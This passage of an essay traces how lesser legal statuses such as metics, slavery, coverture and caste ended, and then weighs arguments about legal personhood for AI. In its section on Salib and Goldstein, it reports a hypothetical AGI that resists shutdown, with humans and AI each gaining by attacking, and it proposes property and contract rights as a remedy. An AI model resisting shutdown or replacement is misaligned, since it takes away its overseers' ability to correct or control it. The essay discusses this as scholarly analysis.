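The cases are not independent either. The three-fifths clause concerned the same people as the slave codes, and coverture came to the colonies with the English common law. Researchers who compare societies have long worried about this problem, because two societies that borrowed a rule from the same place provide less evidence than two that developed it separately. Patterson used a list of 186 societies that the anthropologist George Murdock had selected partly to limit the effect of such borrowing.

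Larger samples have their own problems. Patterson and his assistants first recorded slavery among the Lozi of Zambia as minor and mild, relying on a respected anthropologist's work. Later research showed that it was large-scale and harsh.

The seven cases here are also famous, and long-lasting systems with courts and written statutes are more likely to become famous. Patterson warns against this kind of selection. He writes that a biologist who studied viruses only in patients with chronic pneumonia would get a very distorted picture, because most infections are minor.

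Studying only the lesser statuses that lasted leaves out the schemes that failed early. In 403 BC, for example, Athenian voters rejected Phormisios' plan to limit citizenship to landowners. Nobody knows how many similar proposals never got past a council or lapsed after a few years. Some probably promised a profit or gave a middle group someone to look down on. If the failed schemes had these features as often as the surviving ones, the features cannot explain why the survivors lasted.

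## How the statuses ended

American Samoans still hold a lesser status, but the law no longer recognises the others, from the Athenian metics to Nepal's caste tiers. Some ended in a day, while others took more than a century. For each status, the table gives the year when lawmakers abolished it or its central rule, and the year when the group gained the last major right the law had withheld.

| Status | Kind of ending | Formal end | Last major incident | Gap |
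|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian metics | Disuse | No decree known; lapsed by 229/8 BC | Land ownership and the vote, never granted | n/a |
| Free non-citizens in Roman provinces | Grant from above | 212 or 213 | Came with citizenship | None |
| Junian Latins | Grant from above | 531 | Came with citizenship | None |
| Slaves in the British Caribbean | Purchase | 1834 | Freedom from forced labour, 1838 | 4 years |
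| Slaves in the United States | War | 1865 | A secure vote, 1965 | 100 years |
| People counted at three fifths | War | 1868 | A secure vote, 1965 | 97 years |
| English wives | Piecemeal statute | 1882, for property | Protection from rape by a husband, 1991 | 109 years |
| Muslims in French Algeria | Grant from above, then independence | 1946 | Equal representation, never granted; independence in 1962 | 16 years |
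| Untouchables in India | Independence | 1950 | End of prison work by caste, 2024 | 74 years |
| Lower castes in Nepal | Piecemeal statute | 1963 | Punishment of untouchability in private places, 2011 | 48 years |

Roman slavery is not in the table because no emperor abolished it. The gaps also depend on which restriction counts as the last major one. If voting restrictions count for the Caribbean, as they do for the United States, Jamaica's gap runs to 1944, when all adults there could first vote.

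The two Roman endings have no gap partly because an emperor could change the law alone. Citizenship also gave a Syrian farmer no real say in government, so there was little left to withhold. Where full standing carried political power, those who had it had more reason to withhold the last rights from others. Algeria's settlers, for instance, fought hardest to keep control of who became mayor.

### Who decided and who paid

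People with full standing made most of these decisions. No Caribbean slave voted for the British Parliament of 1833, and all-male legislatures passed the married women's property acts. People with lesser standing had a larger part in the changes that came with independence. Algerian nationalists forced France to leave, and Ambedkar helped to write India's constitution.

Governments differed in how they treated the people who lost by these changes. Husbands received nothing when their wives gained control of their own wages. Britain paid its slave owners, but after the American Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment barred the federal government and the states from paying anyone for the loss of a slave. When the tsar freed Russia's serfs in 1861, they had to pay for the land they received.

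### The Slavery Abolition Act 1833

Parliament passed the *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* in August of that year, and it took effect in the Caribbean on 1 August 1834. The text, as published in the Irish Statute Book, promised owners "a reasonable Compensation" for losing their right to the slaves' services, but it also let them keep those services for several more years.

- On 1 August she stops being a slave and becomes an *apprenticed labourer*, bound to the same planter. She has signed nothing and will learn no trade.
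- She owes him up to 45 hours of work a week until August 1840. A house servant would be free in August 1838.
- He has to supply the food, clothing, lodging and medicine that colonial law had required for slaves, or give her land and time to grow her food.
- He can sell his right to her labour or leave it in his will, but no sale may separate her from her husband, parents or child.
- He can no longer whip her or lock her up. The power to punish her as an apprentice passes to special magistrates, and even they may not have a woman whipped.
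- She can buy her way out at a valuation, even if he objects. Cuban slaves had a similar right.
- Her son is free at once because he is under six. If he lacks adequate support, however, a magistrate must bind him as an apprentice, normally to the same planter, until he is 21. That would be in 1850.

Colonies could also bar apprentices from voting and from public office. Nancy had therefore gained some of the rights of a legal person, such as protection of her family and freedom from private punishment, but not wages or the right to leave. Parliament had created a new, temporary lesser status.

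Britain set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners and gave the freed people nothing. The Conversation's *Tory MPs' historic family links to slavery raise questions about Britain's position* (2023) puts this sum at 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual income, or about 5 per cent of British GDP. It came to roughly £25 for each of the nearly 800,000 people freed. The government had to borrow, and according to the historian Kris Manjapra, the bankers Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore agreed in August 1835 to lend it £15 million. Researchers at University College London have since documented awards to 46,000 slave owners, according to REF 2021, a national assessment of university research.

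The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that many wealthy people in Britain disliked slavery but feared setting a precedent for taking property without payment. Parliament therefore ended the right to own people but compensated owners for what they had already spent. Owners also received the forced labour, so they were paid for losing something they were to keep in part until 1840.

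### Why apprenticeship collapsed

Colonies could shorten apprenticeship or skip it, and Antigua freed all its slaves at once. Elsewhere, many apprentices refused to accept apprenticeship. Plantation workers in St Kitts resolved not to return to work without pay, but the authorities declared martial law and forced them back, according to Making Freedom's *African Apprentices*. In Trinidad, people protested for several days in the capital, Port of Spain.

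Jamaica, where about half of all British slaves had lived, was the main test of apprenticeship. According to King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system*, about 60 special magistrates were supposed to protect the apprentices there. The act gave them sole authority over disputes with employers, but apprentices who refused to work ended up before local magistrates, most of them planters, who ordered floggings or sent them to the treadmill. In 1836 a government inquiry took evidence from apprentices, including James Williams, and called the treadmill at one house of correction an instrument of torture. Joseph Sturge, a Quaker campaigner, publicised the findings. In 1838 a legal judgment held that skilled workers on the estates could not be classed as apprentices. All the remaining apprentices became free on 1 August 1838, two years early for the field workers, who made up about four fifths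 of the total.

The planters had defended apprenticeship as a way to keep workers on the estates. Griffith-Hughes (2003), in *A Mighty Experiment*, argues that the planters' coercion drove Jamaica's workers away. She puts much of the blame for the plantations' decline on the planters and on a British government reluctant to overrule the local assembly.

### Why Parliament acted

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). According to a review of later work in The New York Review of Books, he argued that the British Caribbean went into permanent decline after American independence because of worn-out soil, debt and inefficient labour. In his account, planters survived on protected access to the British market but produced too much sugar for it, and the slave colonies became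 an obstacle as Britain moved towards free trade. "Overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation", Williams wrote.

In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher challenged the claim of decline using British trade statistics, the kind of evidence Williams had used. He argued that Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 against its own economic interest, when its slave system was at the height of its potential. The value of Caribbean trade in both directions rose sharply between the early 1780s and 1800. The region's share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long fall well after 1807.

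These figures are stronger evidence against Williams's account of 1807 than against his account of 1833, because some colonies were weaker by then. But David Eltis, an economic historian, found that the slave population fell by 10.8 per cent in Jamaica and by a quarter in the newer sugar colonies between 1807 and 1834, because planters could no longer buy people from Africa. The abolition of the slave trade in 1807 therefore caused much of the later weakness. Even so, the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined until 1834. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

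Williams still has defenders. Drescher (2011) writes in *Antislavery Debates* that some historians, including Carrington and Ryden, reject his figures. UCL's *Legacies of British Slave-ownership* (2013) keeps a modest version of the economic argument, attributing the 1833 act partly to doubts among financiers and merchants about slavery's long-term value. It also credits a mass campaign and the slaves' resistance, above all the Jamaican rebellion of Christmas 1831. Drescher accepts that revolts mattered. Leaders of the risings in Demerara (now part of Guyana) in 1823 and in Jamaica tried to limit violence and negotiate, which strengthened the campaign in Britain.

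His own explanation rests on that campaign. In 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, and one roll nearly half a mile long carried the names of 187,000 women. Signatures in favour outnumbered those against by more than 250 to one. But most of the people who signed could not vote, and the reviewer objected that Drescher does not show how their opinions became law. Parliament had already ignored mass petitions against giving Catholics equal political rights.

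According to Brown, part of the explanation is that the Reform Act of 1832 widened the franchise for reasons unrelated to slavery, and the new Parliament had fewer supporters of the slaveholders. In 1806, a short-lived government had likewise come to office over other matters, and abolishing the slave trade was one of the few things its members agreed on. Campaigners had been lobbying since 1787 and were ready to use both opportunities.

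Brown thinks the unlikely event was the start of the campaign. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, another interview, he argues that many people already thought slavery wrong but did nothing about it. During the quarrel that led to the American Revolution, colonists blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed colonial planters, which made slavery a political issue. After losing the war, some Britons wanted proof of their country's virtue, and opposing the slave trade was an easy way to provide it. They still needed someone to organise them, and Brown gives most credit to Thomas Clarkson, who was in his twenties and hoped to make his name. Brown thinks that without such a movement, slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

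He concedes that nobody can prove this, and that success became much more likely once the campaign existed. His claim that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force goes too far. Haiti's slaves overthrew slavery in a revolution that began in 1791, sixteen years before Britain gave up its slave trade. But he argues persuasively that profit alone would not have ended slavery, and the trade figures support him.

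### Moral argument, interest and force

Metic status fell out of use in the third century BC, apparently without anyone making a moral case for ending it. Roman emperors also needed little persuasion to end lesser statuses. Justinian gave a moral reason for abolishing Junian Latin status, but owners lost little by the reform because few Latins were left. Cassius Dio, who disliked Caracalla, wrote that the emperor extended citizenship to collect more tax.

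In the United States, moral opposition to slavery helped cause the war that ended it. But only war could overcome the slave states' power to block a constitutional amendment. In Algeria, too, the main reforms came during or just after a war.

Coverture ended with less force and from more mixed motives, since creditors and fathers had money at stake in the property acts. Moral argument probably mattered most in *R v R* in 1991, when no large financial interest opposed the change.

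In India, Ambedkar had argued against caste long before the 1950 constitution, but independence gave him the chance to write his arguments into it. Nepal's rulers faced no comparable political break and moved against caste more slowly.

In most of these cases, moral argument both shaped and limited what reformers asked for, while something else, such as an election or a war, determined when they got it. Brown points out that hardly any British abolitionists asked slaves what they wanted, and that nearly all expected them to go on working after they were free, an expectation that apprenticeship suited.

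### Reversals and replacements

No government in the table restored a formally abolished status by name for more than a few years. But people who still controlled the law often took back particular rights or found another group to fill the old role.

Some took rights back from people who already had them:

- Athenian jurors annulled the grant of citizenship to Lysias and his allies in 403 BC.
- Nepali officials again enslaved Magars ten years after a royal order of 1836 had banned it.
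- Southern states disfranchised Black men from the 1890s.
- Vichy repealed the Crémieux decree in 1940.
- France required most Algerian Muslims, all citizens since 1946, to make a declaration after independence or lose their nationality.

Others built a new lesser status beside or after the old one:

- Southern legislatures passed the Black Codes within a year of the end of slavery.
- Caribbean planters brought in indentured workers, including hundreds of thousands from India, after apprenticeship ended.
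- Indian states passed laws on "habitual offenders" to replace the Criminal Tribes Act.

The replacements came quickly where employers depended on the labour they were losing. Free workers in the Caribbean would not accept the conditions that had made sugar profitable, so planters looked for people whose contracts stopped them from leaving. This also raises a problem for Williams's argument, because a colony producing too much sugar should not have needed to import so many workers to grow it. The reversals mostly took longer, and several came after whoever had enforced the grant collapsed or left. Vichy acted after France's defeat, and southern states acted after federal troops had withdrawn.

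### Whether early votes made the endings last

If people can defend their rights by voting, the end of a lesser status should have lasted better where they got the vote early. Five cases allow a rough test of this.

| Group and date | When they could vote | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Algerian Jews, 1870 | At once | Lost citizenship in 1940, regained it in 1943 |
| Black men in the American South, 1865 | From 1867 | Most lost the vote by the early 1900s |
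| Untouchables in India, 1950 | At once | Parliament strengthened their protection |
| Slaves in the British Caribbean, 1834 | Mostly in the twentieth century | Slavery did not return |
| English wives, 1882 | From 1918 | Kept their property rights |

Two of the three groups that voted early suffered a serious reversal, and neither of the two groups that got the vote later did. This comparison is biased against early voting, because governments did not grant the vote at random. Congress made southern states enfranchise Black men in 1867 because white legislatures had shown what they would do when Black men could not vote. English husbands had less reason to fight back, since many had daughters who gained from the same laws.

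Votes also seem to have protected people while they could use them. Segregation laws became easier to pass once Black southerners had lost the vote. In India, where members of Parliament need Dalit votes, Parliament quickly restored the law against caste atrocities in 2018. But Algerian Jews were a small minority whose citizenship depended on a government in Paris, and Black southerners needed federal troops to reach the polls safely.

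## What the history has been used to argue about AI

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems are legal objects wherever courts or legislatures have settled the question. Their owners have rights over them, but the systems have none. Writers who want to change this and writers who want to keep it have both cited the history of lesser legal statuses in support.

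Writers who use this history to argue about AI do not always mean the same thing by personhood. Alexander and colleagues distinguish *fictional* persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can abolish, from *non-fictional* persons, such as human beings, whose rights rest on what they are. A legislature could make an AI system a fictional person for commercial convenience, but this would imply nothing about its moral status. Slavery and coverture wronged people who were non-fictional persons whatever their legal status. A precedent from Roman commerce therefore cannot support the same claims as one from emancipation.

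### A fund for software agents

Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo, who write on law and technology, have both compared software agents with the Roman slaves who traded through a *peculium*, a fund that usually capped the owner's liability. Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) quotes Pagallo's description of the *peculium* as a sort of "proto-limited liability company".

Suppose a wholesaler gives a purchasing program a fund of £10,000, and the program orders £15,000 of flour that nobody needs. Under ordinary law the wholesaler owes the miller the full price, because courts treat the program as an extension of the business that uses it. Under a modern peculium the miller would recover at most the £10,000 in the fund. The change would move £5,000 of the loss from the wholesaler to the miller and give the program nothing.

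Roman law had safeguards against owners who abused the fund, and a modern version would need them too. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, fears that companies would use AI "persons" to escape blame. If a driverless car were a legal person, he points out, its maker could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, which owns nothing.

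Copying makes the problem worse, because a company could run a thousand copies of its purchasing program with £10 in each fund, while a Roman slave could run only so many shops. Copying would also weaken rules about harm. A Barbados planter who had to hand over a slave to the victim of a theft lost something valuable, but a company that handed over one copy of a program would lose almost nothing.

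Chesterman also thinks discarded slave law is a poor basis for new rules. A rule's origin does not determine whether it works, but the Roman precedent adds little, since a legislature that wants to cap liability can borrow from company law.

### Between person and thing

Other proposals would give AI systems a status of their own. The legal scholar Nadia Banteka has suggested placing them on a sliding scale of personhood. In a 2015 case about two chimpanzees, which Alexander and colleagues quote, a New York judge held that no "in-between" position of personhood exists. Roman and English judges administered in-between positions for centuries, though the New York judge may be right that the label "person" is all or nothing.

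History gives better reasons to doubt the scale. Legal rights do not form a single order, and someone has to decide where each AI system belongs. Rome let Junian Latins become citizens by building ships or milling grain, criteria based on the city's needs rather than on anything about the Latins themselves. A company assessing its own AI systems would likewise have reasons to prefer the rank that cost it least.

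AI systems could also remain property but with added protections, which was roughly the stated aim of the slave codes. In Barbados the protections did little, because nobody could make a claim on a slave's behalf. If AI systems have interests, protections like these would depend on officials willing to act against owners.

Leshem (2026), in *Law's Shifting Circles*, describes a middle status only for AI systems that cannot feel anything but behave as though they can. She argues that American and English law long treated some objects, such as relics, flags and corpses, as having a dignity of their own because of their connection to God, the nation or a human being. She calls these objects *epipersons*. People may own them if they take care of them, and may destroy them if they do so with dignity. For example, relatives may cremate a body, but nobody may abuse it, even if the dead person had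 agreed.

Leshem thinks American law may come to treat a chatbot trained to imitate one particular woman as drawing its standing from her, and one trained on the writing of millions of people as drawing it from the public as a whole. A state could then forbid people to torture a lifelike robot built to cry for help, without stopping its maker from deleting it. Leshem does not say whether the law should develop this way.

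The idea avoids the main wrong of the historical statuses as long as the systems feel nothing. If they do feel, the law would let an owner delete a being with interests of its own. Leshem accepts that her argument would not apply if there were a reasonable chance that the systems were sentient.

She also uses these objects to dispute the claim that the law's circle of concern always grows. The Supreme Court struck down bans on flag desecration in 1989 and 1990 because they violated free speech. In 2006 the Senate came within one vote of the majority needed to propose an amendment to allow such bans again. The treatment of animals has moved in both directions. Since the nineteenth century American lawmakers have protected more kinds of animals from cruelty, but the number of farm animals in the food system rose from 5.2 billion in 1987 to more than 10 billion in 2022. Most of these animals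 lack the protections that pets have.

Chesterman, by contrast, writes that the circle of legal personality "rarely shrinks". The two disagree less than they seem to, because Leshem accepts that the law has on the whole included more human beings over time. Even among human beings, people can lose standing they already had, as Black men did when southern states disfranchised them and Algerian Jews did when the Vichy government took away their citizenship. Neither history is much use for predicting what will happen to AI. The flag cases suggest one obstacle to the status Leshem proposes, since a performer who smashed a lifelike robot to make a political point could claim the same freedom as someone who burns a flag.

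### Trade instead of conflict

Other writers propose giving AI systems some of the rights that people have. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, argues that this would make people safer. The paper is about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as humans at most economically valuable work. Salib and Goldstein expect such systems to have goals that partly conflict with human ones.

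If an AI system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the owner has good reason to switch the first system off, and that system has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening the system with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would not help much either, because people could not credibly promise to keep honouring it.

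Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They argue that each trade would leave both humans and AIs a little better off, so the prospect of many more trades would make peace worth more to each side than winning a conflict. They use corporations as their model, but Athenian metics are a closer one in some ways, because metics had rights of this kind and the city profited from their trade.

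But metics had no say in the terms. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people would keep a promise not to shut AI systems down, but people also write contract law and could change it. They answer that trade gives both sides a lasting reason to honour the bargain. That reason has not always been enough. White landowners in the American South profited from Black workers after 1865, and many still supported laws that took back those workers' rights.

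### Russian serfs and AI workers

Salib and Goldstein make a separate argument about prosperity in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of a longer paper. They argue that if AGI systems belong to their makers, the economy will run on unfree labour, which has usually been bad for growth. Unfree workers hold back effort and have little reason to invent anything, because someone else takes the results. Owners may keep them from the work where they would be most useful. The law also cannot hold them to a contract or make them pay for harm. Salib and Goldstein stress that unfree labour often made owners rich, which helped it last even though it left everyone else poorer.

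The main historical figures come from Russia, where the tsar freed the serfs in 1861. Industrial output reportedly rose by between 39 and 86 per cent and total output by nearly 18 per cent. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017) compared 46 provinces in the European part of the empire, where the share of serfs among rural people ranged from 0.1 per cent in Arkhangelsk to 83 per cent in Mogilev. If serfdom had been holding the economy back, provinces with many serfs should have improved more after 1861, allowing for each province's existing trend.

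After Russia abolished serfdom, the grain harvested per seed sown rose by 16.5 per cent in an average province, and industrial output rose by 48 per cent. Conscripts from private estates who were born after emancipation were 1.35 centimetres taller than those born before it. Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimated an immediate gain of 18 per cent for the whole economy, using a more cautious figure of 38.5 per cent for industry and assuming that services grew as fast as everything else.

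The study also supports the claim about effort. A landlord who saw his serfs produce more could demand more from them the next year, so they had reason to produce less. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Emancipation fixed what former serfs owed, and harvests improved only in provinces where landlords had been unable to commit to stable demands. But a later land reform cancelled nearly half of that gain. It gave land to village communes instead of individual peasants, and many communes periodically redistributed it, so peasants had less reason to improve their plots.

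Markevich and Zhuravskaya's estimates have changed between versions. In an earlier column, *Serfdom and Russian economic development*, they put the gain at 10 per cent in grain and 60 per cent in industry. They thought that freeing the serfs in 1820 would have made Russia twice as rich by 1913, but later reduced this to about one and a half times as rich. In the published study (2018), they describe a "significant but partial catch up" by the provinces where most farm workers had been serfs. The direction of the effect has stayed the same, so it deserves more confidence than its exact size.

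Russia may not be typical, however. The 2017 draft begins with contrary examples, including the American South, where output per person fell sharply after abolition, partly because freed people worked fewer hours. Slave plantations there grew cotton more efficiently than free workers did in Brazil or India, though some historians attribute this to better cotton plants. In their column, Markevich and Zhuravskaya suggest that forced labour did less damage in cotton and tobacco because large plantations had advantages of scale, whereas large grain farms had few. A company running thousands of AI systems together may be more like the plantations than the grain farms in this respect.

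The ratchet effect may not carry over to AI either. Serfs had families to feed and could hide part of their harvest. A developer can choose much of what an AI system is trained to pursue, and can test many copies of it under controlled conditions. Salib and Goldstein reply that every leading system already pursues some goals its makers did not want, and that coercing AGI would be harder and more expensive than coercing people. Their argument is therefore strongest if developers fail to control the goals their systems pursue, since otherwise freeing the systems may produce little extra effort.

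Salib and Goldstein accept that freeing AI workers would cost people something, because the systems would keep part of what they earned. In their example, AI systems end up consuming half of all output. People would then be better off only if the economy were more than twice as large as it would have been with unfree AI. An immediate gain of 18 per cent, as in Russia, would leave them with 59 per cent of what they would otherwise have had. Even a gain of 57 per cent, the 2017 draft's most favourable calculation for Russia by 1913, would leave them with about 79 per cent.

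The bargain would be easier if AI systems took a smaller share. If they consumed only a tenth, the 18 per cent gain would be enough. A lasting difference in growth rates would also be enough, though an economy growing at 5 per cent a year takes 37 years to become twice as large as one of the same initial size growing at 3 per cent. Windfall Trust's version of the argument relies on such a difference, and the Russian study cannot show that free AI labour would produce one. The freed workers in Russia were also human beings, and their better diets were a gain in themselves. Whether higher earnings would be good for an AI system depends on its moral status.

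### Counting systems that an owner can copy

Contract and property rights would not give AI systems political weight. But if a government counted them as residents or let them vote, the people who controlled them could gain political power, as slaveholders gained House seats under the three-fifths clause from the people they enslaved.

Suppose two regions, North and South, each have 100,000 people and share a council whose 20 seats are divided in proportion to population. A company in the South owns AI systems, and the law counts every five of them as three residents.

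| AI systems in the South | South's count | North's count | South's seats | North's seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 160,000 | 100,000 | 12 | 8 |
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 16 | 4 |
| 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 18 | 2 |

The South gains seats although no person has moved and no AI system has voted. Its new members answer to its human voters, many of whose jobs may depend on the company. Lowering the ratio would only raise the number of copies needed. If the law counted a hundred systems as one resident, the company could still win 16 seats with 30 million copies. Slaveholders could increase the number of people they enslaved only through births and purchases, but a company can start new copies as fast as it can find computers to run them.

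Letting AI systems vote for themselves would be no safer. In a town where 22,000 people support one candidate and 18,000 support the other, a company could reverse the result by running 5,000 copies of a model trained to share the company's opinions. The law might instead give each model one vote, however many copies were running, but then the company could train many slightly different models, and somebody would have to decide which were different enough to count separately. Alexander and colleagues limit their case for personhood to AI systems that are "suitably individuated", and this example shows why that condition would matter.

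### Laws that exclude AI systems

Some American states have already ruled out personhood for AI. An *exclusion law* is a statute that declares AI systems unable to be legal persons. Leshem cites four:

- Idaho bars personhood for AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects.
- North Dakota leaves the same four categories out of the definition of "person" that applies throughout its statutes.
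- Utah forbids government bodies to recognise legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, inanimate objects and other things.
- Tennessee has a provision that deals specifically with AI.

By spring 2026, legislators had introduced similar bills in Alaska, California, Missouri, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Washington. The Ohio bill would also forbid treating AI systems as conscious. A legislature cannot decide by vote whether a machine is conscious, though it can decide who may own land.

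North Dakota's act passed in 2023 by 47 votes to none in the senate and 85 to 5 in the house. Its sponsor, Cole Christensen, said he did not believe human rights were equal or inferior to those of "spiders, rocks, or artificial intelligence". Besides AI, supporters were concerned about campaigns to grant personhood to rivers, and Utah's legislators mentioned a lawsuit on behalf of a zoo elephant.

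The best argument for these laws is that they keep people responsible for what their machines do. Chesterman lists a rule of human exclusivity among the options open to governments, partly because it would stop judges from gradually extending personhood. He thinks any country could make AI systems legal persons but none should do so now. North Dakota's definition denies AI systems both the benefits and the burdens of personhood, so a company cannot easily make its software take the blame. Slave law, by contrast, called Amy a person in order to punish her but gave her few of a person's rights.

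Leshem objects that the legislators treated personhood as all or nothing. They excluded every inanimate object, apparently without thinking of corpses or the flag, which the law has long protected in ways that fit neither category. But the exclusion laws don't necessarily prevent such protections for AI. Idaho and North Dakota also exclude animals from personhood, and a state can still punish cruelty to animals.

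A better objection is that the laws exclude AI as a kind, whatever individual systems may be capable of. In Waldron's terms this is a sortal rule, like those that fixed a person's place by race or caste. Such a rule does no harm to a rock, but applied to a machine that could suffer, it would repeat part of the old mistake, and the machine would depend on others to correct it, much as most slaves did. Chesterman wants to keep personhood possible in case a system ever shows lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability. Ordinary statutes do so, since a later legislature can repeal them by a simple majority. The owners of AI systems might well resist repeal, but some might prefer personhood if it reduced their own liability.

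### Critics of the comparison with slavery

Chesterman calls the analogy between emancipation and the recognition of machines "powerful but perilous". He thinks it risks trivialising the achievements of the human rights struggle, because it leaves out the difference between feeling something and simulating it. He draws on what the legal scholar Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart call the *android fallacy*, the tendency to credit a machine with moral agency because it behaves socially. Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale go further, arguing that giving robots a right not to be harmed or turned off would undermine human rights.

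The judges who upheld slavery had evidence that slaves were human, and some of them, such as Walker in Alabama, said they were. The moral status of AI systems, by contrast, is uncertain, and Leshem thinks that present systems almost certainly cannot feel anything.

Chesterman's account of emancipation is less convincing. He writes that it shows the law extending standing to more people "when confronted with undeniable moral evidence", which no AI system yet offers. But the evidence about slaves had been undeniable for centuries before governments freed them, and a war or a change of government usually decided when they acted. So even clear proof that an AI system could suffer might not change the law for a long time.

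Such proof would also be harder to recognise, because developers can shape what a system says about itself. Slaveholders claimed that their slaves were content, but slaves contradicted them by running away. A developer could train a system to prefer serving and to say it was happy, so nobody could safely treat this as consent. Complaints would be equally doubtful. According to Leshem, some companies have reportedly instructed their models to make no claims about their own consciousness, while the makers of AI companions have a commercial reason to make them seem alive.

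Freeing an AI system, even one that deserved it, would raise questions that freeing people did not. If a court freed one copy of a program, its owner might still have a thousand identical ones. If the freed copy then made more, lawmakers would have to decide whether those were also free and whether to limit their number. Roman jurists faced a simpler version of this problem with the children of freed women, since people cannot have children nearly as fast as a program can be copied.

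Leshem rejects the general rule that lawmakers in doubt should include whoever has been left out, though the history might seem to teach it. Wrongly including something can also do serious harm. Giving moral standing to corpses, for example, might prevent crash tests that save lives. She cites AI safety researchers who warn that either mistake could be disastrous with AI. Denying standing to systems that could suffer might be a wrong on an enormous scale, and granting it to systems that could not might make it harder for people to keep control. Freeing enslaved people never carried the risk of giving standing to something that could not suffer.
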